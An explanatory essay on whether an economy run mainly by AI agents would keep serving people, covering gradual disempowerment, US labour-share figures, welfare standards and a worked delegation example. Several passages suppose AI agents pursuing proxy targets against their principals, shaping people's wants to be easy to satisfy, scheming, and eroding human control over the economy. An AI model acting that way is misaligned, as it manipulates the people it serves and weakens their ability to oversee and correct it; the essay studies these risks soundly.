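# Whether an economy run mainly by AI agents can keep serving human interests

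## How market economies have come to serve people, and what AI agents change

In a market economy, buyers and sellers, rather than a central authority, decide most of what the economy produces and at what price. People have some influence over production when they buy things, work and invest their savings, and many also have it through owning part of a business or a pension fund. People and companies have begun to hand some of this activity to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, including buying, selling and investing, with little human direction along the way. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that companies may deploy such systems across the economy within the coming decade. Researchers disagree about whether an economy in which AI agents made most of the decisions would keep producing what people want and need.

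### How a market ties production to wants

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a cup of coffee to explain how production is linked to what people want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain going. Most of them do it for their own pay and will never meet the buyer. They need the buyer's money, and the buyer has money mainly from doing useful work for somebody else.

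Prices link the parts of this chain. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, coffee becomes scarcer and its price rises. Some drinkers switch to tea, mostly those who care least about coffee or have the least to spend. Growers in other countries see the higher price and plant more trees, and an investor who expects the price to stay high lends them the money. The growers hire pickers, whose spending creates demand for other goods. A few years later there is more coffee and the price comes down. The investor's loan is an example of capital allocation, the decisions about which firms, machines and projects receive investment. These decisions determine what an economy will be able to make ten years later.

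Markets respond to a want only if there is money behind it. A rich person can have a second kitchen built while a hungry person with no income has no effect on what farmers plant. How well a market serves people therefore depends on how many of them have an income, which most people get from work. Markets also meet demand whether or not it is ethical. Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have supported trades most people now find repugnant, and that human trafficking continues because some people pay for it.

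### Acting through others

Much of this activity already runs through intermediaries. A nurse pays part of her salary into a pension every month, and a fund manager chooses which companies her savings will finance. Economists call the nurse the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf somebody acts. The manager is her agent, and handing over the decision is called delegation. If the manager uses an AI agent to pick the shares, the manager is the AI agent's immediate principal, but the money is still the nurse's, and she may never learn that the AI agent exists.

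Some of what the nurse wants can be lost at each handover. She wants a decent income from the age of 67, and may also want the hospital in her town to stay open. The manager's fees grow with the size of the fund, so he compares his returns with his rivals'. He gives the AI agent a target, say the highest return over twelve months at a certain level of risk. The AI agent can meet that target by buying into a company that profits from closing the hospital. The delegation wedge is the difference between what an agent pursues and what is good for its principal.

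This problem predates AI. Human managers have enriched themselves at savers' expense for as long as there have been funds, and an AI agent might well be cheaper and more honest. But human managers also spend their salaries in shops, hope to retire one day, and can refuse orders that appal them. Nobody designed these small ties between the investment business and ordinary human life, and they disappear when an AI agent replaces the manager.

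### Early statements of the worry

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took that thought to its conclusion in a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay, *Ascended Economy?*, which he called speculative. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer is a mother who drives her child to football. Then the company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots, and an automated fund takes over the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each replacement makes sense for profit, but by the end no human purpose is left in the chain.

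Alexander doubted parts of his own story. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies, so a closed loop of machines trading with machines should arise only by accident. He also thought every chain of ownership ought to end in a human shareholder, though he added "is this right?" in brackets. The accident he took most seriously was a long chain of delegation. If a hundred layers separate a mining company from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the one below it wants, the hundredth may be doing something that serves nobody.

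The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, models people and machines alike as entities that use up resources to maintain or multiply themselves and that supply something useful to production. Standard economics instead treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that absorb investment. In Korinek's model, an economy consisting only of machines can function, though the model doesn't show how likely one is. People are in danger when machines compete with them for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The title of an earlier version, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), refers to the economist who feared that population would outgrow the food supply.

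### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues gave the worry its fullest form in January 2025. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of control by AI systems. They describe a slow loss of human influence that needs no plot and no sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
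2. Two kinds of tie keep them that way. Explicit ties are deliberate human actions such as voting and consumer choice. Implicit ties come from the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of tie weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
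5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others more likely. A company can use economic power to influence regulation, for example, and gain more economic power from the result.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case can no longer secure even basic needs.

The second claim is the unusual one. Explicit ties in the economy are familiar, such as boycotts, strikes, buying according to one's values, refusing to work in certain industries and giving to causes. Implicit ties are harder to notice because nobody intends them. An employer whose workers are too ill or hungry to work has no output. A government that lets its population starve runs short of taxpayers and soldiers. Consumer choice can be either explicit or implicit. People who boycott a company are trying to change what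 it does, while people who buy coffee every day influence growers without thinking about it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that most of people's influence on the economy is of this unintended kind.

They say that people underrate the implicit ties because nobody has ever seen an economy without them. For the same reason, nobody has observed what happens when the ties go. The closest test may be retired people, who supply no labour but whom shops still serve because they have pensions and savings. So an individual can do without the labour tie as long as their claims on income hold. But retired people live among workers and voters who expect to retire themselves and so have good reason to uphold those claims. It is much less clear whether property would protect a whole population whose work nobody needed.

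Past automation did not break these ties, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would, because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate and why. AI may come to do both across nearly all mental work, leaving displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. Competition would then discourage close human oversight, because a firm that insisted on it would lose business to faster rivals that did not.

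80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, takes the argument seriously in its overview *Gradual disempowerment* but is very uncertain how likely any of it is. The most substantial reason for doubt it lists is that capable AI systems could help people notice the problem and deal with it, provided the systems are not scheming against them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply with their fifth claim, that those who profit from the change would also have growing influence over the politics and public opinion that a correction would need.

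### Two figures for the United States

Kulveit and colleagues give two American figures to show how much today's economy depends on people. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

The first figure is about right for the present. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* puts consumer spending at 67.9% of GDP in 2024. But the share has been less stable than they suggest. It stayed between 58% and 62% from 1951 to 1982, and was 48.4% in 1944, at the height of the war. The consumer share alone is a poor gauge of human influence, because people also decide on business investment and government purchases, which make up most of the rest. The lower share in 1965 is therefore weak evidence that the American economy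 rested on people less then than it does now.

Labour's share is harder to check because statisticians define it in several ways. The 60% comes from an academic dataset. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers only businesses outside farming, and puts the share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* shows employees' pay and benefits falling from 53.0% of all the income that production generates in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025. A news report, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), attributes its still lower figure for the third quarter of 2026 to the Commerce Department. These figures do not refute the 60%, because none comes from the academic series, but they make "remarkably stable" look out of date.

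Employees lost 2.1 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, but 1.3 of those points went in 2022, before firms had AI agents to use, so it would be a mistake to attribute the decline to them. The level also has a precedent, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded 49.5% for 1929. AI may have contributed to the fall in 2026, but these totals do not separate its effect from that of other causes.

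Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce what households can spend, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Since 1980, however, consumer spending has grown as a share of US GDP while labour's share has fallen to a record low. Households also live on dividends, pensions, state benefits and borrowing, which have evidently been enough to make up for a loss of a few percentage points. If labour's share fell towards zero, these sources would have to replace most of people's current income, and the American record does not show whether they could.

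### What "run mainly by AI agents" could mean

An economy "run mainly by AI agents" can mean at least three things. AI agents might make most economic decisions, they might make the decisions that account for most of the value, or humans might in practice be unable to overrule most decisions.

A hypothetical town makes a thousand purchases and investments in a week, 950 of them for £20 each and 50 for £10,000 each. If AI agents handle only the small ones, they make 95% of the decisions but move less than 4% of the money. These shares are roughly reversed if they handle only the large ones. If they handle all thousand, they run the town's economy by both measures, but people can still change course if they have a day to cancel, a clear account of what the agent chose, and somewhere else to buy. In another town, AI might decide only who gets credit, yet people couldn't correct its decisions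 if nobody at the bank understood the system well enough.

People may have the legal authority to overrule an agent but be unable to use it in practice. 80,000 Hours describes a company board that goes against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have their legal powers, but using them to overrule the AI harms the company. People could also lose practical control if agents trade faster than people can follow, or for reasons that people cannot reconstruct. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, concludes that people's control over a machine-driven economy, and their benefit from it, will depend on how well they can monitor and verify what their agents do.

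The last of the three meanings bears most directly on human interests, because people who can overrule their agents can correct a bad outcome, however many decisions they have delegated. But losing that ability would not necessarily mean that the economy had stopped serving people. 80,000 Hours allows that a society controlled by benevolent AI systems could look like a utopia.

At the end of 2026 the American economy is far from the second and third of these conditions, and probably from the first. AI agents can compare prices, negotiate contract terms and complete purchases for a user, and common technical standards let agents from different companies exchange messages and use outside services. Simpler programs have long made trades and product recommendations in bulk, so machines might already make most choices if every automated one is counted, but few of those programs carry out multi-step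 tasks as an AI agent does. Measured by value, people still make most of the choices. Households were spending at a rate of $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked outside farming were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, which makes a wholesale replacement of the people who manage, buy and sell unlikely. Most firms and households could also still switch an agent off and do the job themselves, as they did a few years ago. However, these statistics record that a household bought a refrigerator or that a purchasing clerk worked forty hours, not whether the person or an AI agent made the choice.

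## What it could mean for an economy to serve human interests

Nobody can tell from statistics on spending and jobs whether an economy serves people without first deciding what serving them means. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they leave aside whether the result is ethical or just. Most economists start from a similar idea. Other economists and philosophers focus on how people feel, what they are able to do, or how much say they have.

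All of these standards condemn a famine. They give different answers about an economy that is rich in one way and poor in another, and AI agents might well produce one of those. Four imaginary cases bring out the differences:

- In economy A, GDP rises from 100 to 1,000 while human consumption rises from 70 to 140. People are twice as rich, but what they consume falls from 70% of GDP to 14%. The other 860 goes mostly on data centres, power stations and factories that supply other factories.
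- In economy B, AI agents satisfy every want that people have, after first shaping those wants to be easy to satisfy.
- In economy C, everyone flourishes. People are healthy, have friends and absorbing things to do, and choose freely among the goods on offer. But no vote, strike, boycott or lawsuit can change how the economy works.
- In economy D, one person owns everything and everyone else lives on small gifts from the owner. The outcome is nevertheless Pareto efficient, a term that economists use in a narrow sense.

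### Satisfied wants and Pareto efficiency

Early welfare economists tried to add up happiness. Their successors gave this up, partly because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to see wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from what people chose. If a man buys tea when coffee costs the same, he presumably prefers tea, and economists call this a revealed preference.

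A person's choice to buy tea doesn't show whether his tea matters more than his neighbour's heating. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture in economics (Sen, 1999), recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists in the 1930s that such comparisons between people had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. That left one criterion of improvement, the Pareto comparison, under which a change is definitely for the better if at least one person gains and nobody loses. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible, so that any gain for one person would make somebody else worse off. The first welfare theorem, the best-known argument for competitive markets, concerns efficiency in this sense only.

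Economy D passes this test, which in Sen's words "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". Suppose ten people share 140 units of goods. An equal division gives them 14 each, while a division like the one in D gives the owner 131 and the other nine 1 each. Both are Pareto efficient, provided the owner has a use for all 131, because giving one person more would mean taking it from another.

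Economy A is a Pareto improvement on the old economy if everyone's income doubles, which a doubled average does not guarantee. Even then, it is inefficient if any part of the 860 could go to people without leaving anybody worse off, now or later. It can be efficient only if that spending benefits somebody, such as savers waiting for a return, future consumers, or the machines themselves if they have interests of their own. An economy that doubles everyone's income can therefore fail an efficiency test that economy D passes with nine people in ten destitute.

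### Weighing one person against another

Condemning D requires comparing people. A social welfare function does this by ranking outcomes for a society according to how each person fares. The oldest is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's benefit. In the ten-person example, suppose that each person's benefit is the square root of what they consume, so each extra unit helps less than the last. The equal division then scores 37.4 and D scores 20.4. A function that counts only the worst-off person also ranks the equal division higher, because that person consumes 14 units under it and 1 under D.

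These functions can lead to very different decisions. Sen describes someone who, because of a disability, gets less enjoyment out of any given income. A planner who maximised total enjoyment would give this person less income than everyone else, since others would get more enjoyment from the same money. But a planner who cared most about the worst-off person would probably give them more. Neither planner can justify the choice with data, because it is a judgement about fairness.

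Asking people to rank the possible outcomes and then combining their rankings doesn't avoid the judgement. Imagine three councillors who must spend a windfall. The first ranks hospitals above tax cuts and tax cuts above parks, the second ranks tax cuts first, then parks, then hospitals, and the third ranks parks first, then hospitals, then tax cuts. Hospitals beat tax cuts by two votes to one, tax cuts beat parks, and parks beat hospitals. Condorcet noticed this problem at the time of the French Revolution. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow published a much more general result, which he later refined. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society, and asked four things of them:

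1. The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
3. Society's choice among some options depends only on how people rank those options.
4. No single person dictates the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. AI agents told to do what people collectively want would face the same obstacle, even if they knew everyone's rankings perfectly. They would also need to know how much is at stake for each person, and somebody would have to tell them how to weigh it. Sen devoted much of his own work to allowing more information of this kind, including partial comparisons between people. We can see that a meal matters more to a hungry person in D than to the owner without being able to compare every pair of lives.

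### Wants that somebody else has shaped

Everyone in economy B gets what they want, so nobody there could be better off by their own current standards. If that seems wrong, the reason can't simply be that their wants have a cause, because all wants do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people learn much of what they want from their culture, and that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western love of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

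Philosophers worry about two specific kinds of influence. Adaptive preferences are wants that have narrowed to what a person has or can imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no idea what either life would be like. Manipulated preferences are wants that somebody has instilled for their own purposes, as when a company designs a game to be hard to put down. Economy B would probably contain both, since children who grew up there would know nothing else.

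One response is to judge wellbeing by experience instead of by wants. Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in happiness, which *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) defines as a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Hedonists can therefore object to B if the agents have instilled wants like those in an example from Derek Parfit. He imagined a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more every morning, and severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. Each dose satisfies a desire, but nobody has any reason to start taking the drug.

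But the hedonist has no complaint if the instilled wants are pleasant to satisfy. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment tests how far people accept this. The machine gives its user whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel, and the user doesn't know that none of it is happening. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things, not only to feel as if they had done them. Hedonists can answer that people find real activities more absorbing than the pursuit of pleasure, and so have good reason to value them for themselves even if only pleasure matters in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example. The example also has practical relevance, because Kulveit and colleagues think that engaging virtual worlds and pleasure-giving drugs could be abundant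 in an economy where people could no longer get some necessities.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use only people's choices to judge which options are better for them, but allow those choices to be inconsistent. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may sway a choice but shouldn't count when judging the result, such as which option is the default. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If someone orders fruit for tomorrow's lunch but takes the cake when tomorrow comes, the two choices conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel leave open which option is better. In a related paper, Bernheim argues that the alternatives, inferring wellbeing from choices or measuring it directly, both face serious conceptual difficulties.

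Bernheim and Rangel also consider what happens when someone else makes the choice. If a woman would pick a red car, an agent can safely order one for her, because she gets the same car either way. But if part of what she wanted was to choose the car herself, she loses that by delegating, and her past choices are a poor guide to whether the loss is worth it.

This method gives no clear answer in economy B, because people chose one thing before the agents shaped their wants and another afterwards. An analyst may drop choices that people made while being manipulated, but that might leave no choices to study for anyone born into B. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, that an analyst already needs a view of what a good life involves to decide which conditions are ancillary or which influences are manipulation, and that choices alone can't supply this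 view. Bernheim and Rangel concede part of this. They accept that analysts will make these distinctions differently, and think their method helps by showing where they differ.

The economist Robert Sugden gave up looking for people's true preferences. On his opportunity standard, an economy serves people if they can get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, as far as others are willing to supply it. It doesn't matter what they choose or whether their choices are consistent. The standard is attractive because it lets nobody overrule other people's choices "for their own good". But B meets it as long as other goods stay on sale, even if the agents have made sure that no one will ever want them.

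### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think the trouble lies in how economists and engineers record what people want. A preference ordering shows that a person ranks a career above a family, but not whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. They describe how information about what a user wants is lost on its way up through a social media business, even if nobody intends the user any harm. The user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

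They propose "thick models of value", which record what people care about together with the reasons and social practices that give it meaning. Such a model should do three things: distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and fads, represent values that people hold in common, and give guidance in situations that nobody foresaw. It restricts what can count as a value without prescribing which values anyone should hold, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction, which they think many theories combine:

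1. A value has to be of the right type. Getting rich wouldn't qualify if the person wants money only for what it buys.
2. It has to come from real practice, for example from having faced a moral problem or from a rule that a community actually accepts.
3. It has to pass some basic test of fitness. Honesty does, because it is useful to many different people in many different situations.
4. It has to improve on another value in a way that people can explain, for instance by correcting something the earlier one left out.

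Klingefjord and colleagues, whose work Edelman and colleagues describe, had a language model interview people about their values. The interviews covered what people would pay attention to in deciding hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who wanted the answer "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to care about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. The participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

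That is encouraging, but it concerns a chatbot's answers, and fitting an economy to people's values is a much bigger task. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Economy B also poses a problem for their way of telling growth from manipulation, which relies partly on asking whether a person would endorse the change on reflection. Agents able to shape a person's wants could presumably shape the reflection too, and an interview conducted by a language model gives them an obvious opportunity. The test therefore needs reflection that the agents have not steered, for example in conversation with people who have other sources of advice. Where that is possible, this standard gives the clearest reason for rejecting B. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, reaches a similar verdict using formal economics, arguing that satisfying a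 want somebody induced is worth less than satisfying one the person formed freely.

### Flourishing without a say

Economy C is harder to object to. Its people feel well, have what they want, and their wants have not been tampered with, but they have no power to change the arrangement.

Under the capability approach, Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a society by what its people are able to do and be. Unlike measures of satisfaction, this approach counts options that people don't use. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The approach also differs from measures of income because it accounts for the different amounts of help people need to do the same things. A wheelchair user may need a ramp and a car to get to work when a neighbour can walk. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking an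 effective part in political choices, so the people in C lack something important however well they live.

Objective list theories, which hold that certain goods make a life better whether or not the person wants them, can support the same point. Such a theory may include autonomy among these goods. If autonomy does belong on the list, the people in C are not fully flourishing, and the description of the economy comes close to contradicting itself.

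One could also make continued human control a standard in its own right, so that an economy serves people only as long as they can change it. The best argument for this comes from the history of values. Edelman and colleagues observe that more general moral principles supported societies' rejection of slavery, so it was not merely a change in taste. If an economy had been designed in 1750 to satisfy the values then dominant in Europe, and no one could alter it, it would still have slavery today. Every earlier generation made moral mistakes, and people in 2026 probably do too.

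A second argument is about safety. Michael Dickens, a blogger who favours pausing frontier AI development, expects people to keep their civil liberties after superintelligence arrives only if whoever controls the AI lets them. He also argues, in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), that free people are reasonably good at improving their own lives. If the system running C began to neglect some group of people, they could complain but not do anything about it.

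However, the value of human control depends on how people use it. People run today's economy, and it still contains human trafficking. A parent whose child would be healthier in C might reasonably give up a vote that was never likely to decide anything. Human control can also be held by very few people, as in D, where a single human owner has complete control.

AI companies also disagree about this. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that top AI executives are pushing back against the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely doubts that this is consistent with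 building machines to replace people, which nobody voted for. At Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven economic policies separately for welfare and agency. That seems wise, because a monthly payment from the state could greatly improve a person's welfare without giving them any more influence.

### Which economies pass

The table compares A with the economy that came before it, and assumes that its gains reach most people.

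| Standard | A: richer, smaller share | B: shaped wants | C: flourishing, no say | D: one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Improved, but probably inefficient | Pass | Pass, if people want no say | Pass |
| Social welfare function | Pass | Depends what counts as benefit | Pass | Fail |
| Experienced wellbeing | Pass | Pass, if pleasant | Pass | Fail |
| Capabilities | Pass, if necessities stay affordable | Fail, if real options narrow | Fail | Fail |
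| Opportunity (Sugden) | Pass | Pass, if other goods stay on sale | Pass | Pass |
| Consistent choice (Bernheim and Rangel) | Pass | No clear answer | Pass | Pass |
| Thick models of value | Depends what people gain | Fail | Fail, if people value self-government | Fail |
| Human control | Depends who directs the 860 | Fail | Fail | Only the owner has it |

D passes three of the standards because they take ownership as given and test only whether people could do better from there. It passes Sugden's, for example, because nobody prevents a willing buyer from meeting a willing seller, even though nine people out of ten have nothing to offer. The standards disagree about C because some judge people's lives by how well they go, while others judge them partly by what people could do to change them. The disagreement about B is over whether a want is evidence of what is good for a person regardless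 of where the want came from.

Apart from the charge of waste, Economy A does not clearly fail any of the standards, although it is the case closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If something is wrong with A, it has to do with the fall from 70% to 14%.

### Does it matter if people's share shrinks?

Kulveit and colleagues call economy A's condition relative disempowerment. People keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, but their influence over the economy declines relative to everything else happening in it. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet even their basic needs while the economy as a whole looks rich.

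They describe three routes to the absolute kind. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because other customers pay better. Or people might lose the ability to take part in economic decisions at all, like cattle on an industrial farm, which others feed and house for purposes the cattle don't understand. The cattle comparison fits the definition awkwardly, since such cattle have their basic needs met, and it describes a badly motivated version of economy C. Loss of control and material deprivation can occur separately, so it is clearer to track both than to place them on one scale from mild to severe.

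A smaller share is arguably a harm in itself. If a woman owns 70% of a company worth £100 million and later 14% of one worth £1 billion, her holding has doubled in value, but she used to choose the directors and now other shareholders can outvote her. If she cared about what the company did, the extra money doesn't make up for losing that control. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about humanity. They write that even if life got no worse than it is now, losing the ability to direct resources towards ends of our choosing would be an enormous loss of human potential. People may also lose consumption. With 70% of an economy that had grown from 100 to 1,000, they would consume 700 instead of 140. How much of that missing 560 counts as a loss depends on whether the economy could have grown tenfold while people consumed it. If the growth came from reinvesting nearly everything in machines,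 they could never have consumed 700.

A more convincing view may be that the falling share endangers later welfare, because some goods are fixed in supply. Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on them. People's land shrinks from 70 plots to 14 even though they have twice as much money. They may have enough extra films, medicines and gadgets to double their total consumption and still be unable to afford a house with a garden. Korinek's 2018 model of machines competing for scarce resources includes the same pressure. People's political influence could also shrink if those who direct the other 86% spend some of it on lobbying. Human consumption would then depend on rules that people were less and less able to defend. On this view, a 14% share is tolerable in itself but makes a further fall harder to stop.

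Or perhaps the share doesn't matter. Britain accounts for a much smaller part of world output than it did in Victorian times, yet its people live far better, largely because other countries grew too and traded with them. The American economy also stayed under human control when consumer spending fell below half of GDP during the Second World War. Kulveit and colleagues write that a similar shift in culture, with AI systems producing most of it and people still enjoying it, is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though they still worry that people would be less able to steer it.

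In the wartime case, people still decided what the rest of output was for and could change it back after the war. If people own and direct the 860 in economy A, it may be a large investment in their own future. If AI agents direct it towards whatever makes the machine sector grow fastest, the share is still 14%, but the rest of the economy no longer depends on human wants, and the danger is real even while people are getting richer. The British example is less reassuring than it looks because the people whose economies outgrew Britain's were also customers with human needs, so world production continued to serve people.

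### Whose interests

"People are twice as rich" leaves open which people are richer. In economy D, average wealth may be very high because the owner's fortune counts towards the average. An investment agent that maximises returns serves its owners' interests, at least as they have stated them, without taking account of people who have no savings. Anyone defending an economy that serves only owners needs an argument for why ownership should decide whose interests count. The Pareto criterion cannot provide that argument because it takes the existing distribution as its starting point.

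Future people complicate both A and C. In A, part of the 860 might be investment that makes everyone's grandchildren rich. Someone who counts only the living would call it waste, while someone who counts future people equally might want even more of it, as long as it eventually reaches people instead of just building more machines forever. In C, the present generation might agree to the bargain, but later generations would inherit it and couldn't refuse it. Future people also can't reveal their preferences by buying things, so anyone applying a standard based on choices has to guess what they would choose.

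Perrier sorts non-human entities in an economy, including AI systems, into four classes. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses on somebody else's behalf and doesn't count separately. An agent counts because it makes self-directed decisions, and a welfare subject counts because it is conscious or can feel. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system is conscious, and separates the power to decide from having welfare, so a trading system may move billions without having any interests.

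On Perrier's account, whether an outcome is efficient can depend on who is counted as having welfare. In economy A, the 860 looks like waste if the machines are tools. If they are welfare subjects and benefit from it, moving any of it to people would make the machines worse off, so A may be efficient after all. A utilitarian who counted AI systems might even prefer an economy with very few humans, if machines could produce more wellbeing from the same resources. One can hold that AI systems might matter morally and still ask separately whether an economy serves human beings, because a combined total could hide a loss for people behind a large gain for machines.

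### What a definition has to specify

Nobody can check whether an economy serves human interests without first specifying whose interests count, what standard to use, what alternative to compare it with, and what period to consider.

Two analysts may agree on every statistic about economy A and still reach different conclusions about it. One measures what everyone now alive consumes over ten years, compares it with the old economy, and reports that living standards have doubled. The other includes people born over the next century and asks what they will be able to do and change. He compares A with an economy that has the same technology but where people still direct most investment, and he reports a serious decline.

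Such claims most often go wrong in their choice of comparison. Economy A can easily beat today's economy, while an economy in which people keep 70% of a tenfold expansion may be impossible. The fair comparison is with an economy that people could have brought about with the same technology. How long a period to consider depends on whether people can still change course. If they can, judging the economy after ten years is useful because they can act on the result. In economy C they can't, so a good first decade is weak evidence about whether to enter it.

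## The efficiency theorem for markets, and what delegation does to it

By the first welfare theorem, any competitive market in equilibrium serves people, though only in the narrow sense of Pareto efficiency. One step of the proof depends on people choosing for themselves.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm picks its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand for every good. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including future goods and effects on third parties such as pollution. Trading must cost nothing, everyone must have the same information, and nobody can be powerful enough to move prices. The proof also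 needs the mild assumption that, whatever a person has, some small change to it would please them more.

Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, a set of lecture notes, proves the theorem by contradiction:

1. Suppose the market has settled, but some other feasible arrangement would make Bob better off and nobody worse off.
2. At market prices, Bob's new bundle must cost more than the one he bought. Otherwise he would have bought it.
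3. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the change to get something they liked even more.
4. Added up over everybody, the new arrangement therefore costs more than the old one.
5. People consume what they owned at the start plus what firms produce. They owned the same things in both cases, so the firms' output must be worth more in the new arrangement.
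6. Then at least one firm could have made a larger profit at the going prices. But every firm was already making the largest profit it could, so the better arrangement cannot exist.

The theorem does not guarantee any particular distribution, because the proof starts from what people already own, even if that is as unequal as in economy D. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the market as maximising a weighted total of everyone's welfare, in which people who start with little get little weight.

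The theorem also doesn't show that a market will ever reach equilibrium. Quint points out that some economies have no equilibrium, and that even where one exists, the proof gives no reason to expect the market to reach it. This may be a practical problem for AI agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced the human subjects of classic double-auction experiments, where buyers and sellers both make offers, with language models. The models' markets converged on equilibrium more slowly than human ones or not at all, and allocated goods less efficiently.

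### An agent that overvalues bread

Step 2 assumes that the person who chooses is also the person who benefits. Economists rarely state this assumption because it is obviously true when Bob does his own shopping. A small example shows what happens when it is false.

Ana and Ben each have 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine. Both value the two goods equally, and their utility is the square root of bread times wine, so each starts with a utility of 10. They have no reason to trade. Now Ana delegates her trading to an AI agent that wrongly weights bread at 0.8 and wine at 0.2, so it maximises bread^0.8 × wine^0.2. With utilities of this form, the share of wealth a buyer spends on each good equals that good's weight. The agent therefore spends 80% of Ana's wealth on bread, while Ben spends 50% of his.

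Let p be the price of a loaf in bottles of wine. Each person's goods are then worth 10p + 10 bottles. Together they spend 1.3 times that amount on bread, and the 20 loaves on the market are worth 20p. Supply equals demand when 13p + 13 = 20p, so the price is 13/7, or about 1.86 bottles a loaf.

| | Ana's bread and wine | Ana's utility | Ben's bread and wine | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
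| Both choose for themselves | 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Ana's agent overvalues bread | 12.3 and 5.7 | 8.4 | 7.7 and 14.3 | 10.5 |
| A possible alternative | 9 and 9 | 9 | 11 and 11 | 11 |

Ben gains because he can sell bread for more than it is worth to either of them. But both are worse off than in the last row, which uses the same 20 loaves and 20 bottles. The outcome is therefore inefficient, even though the market has cleared and nobody has cheated.

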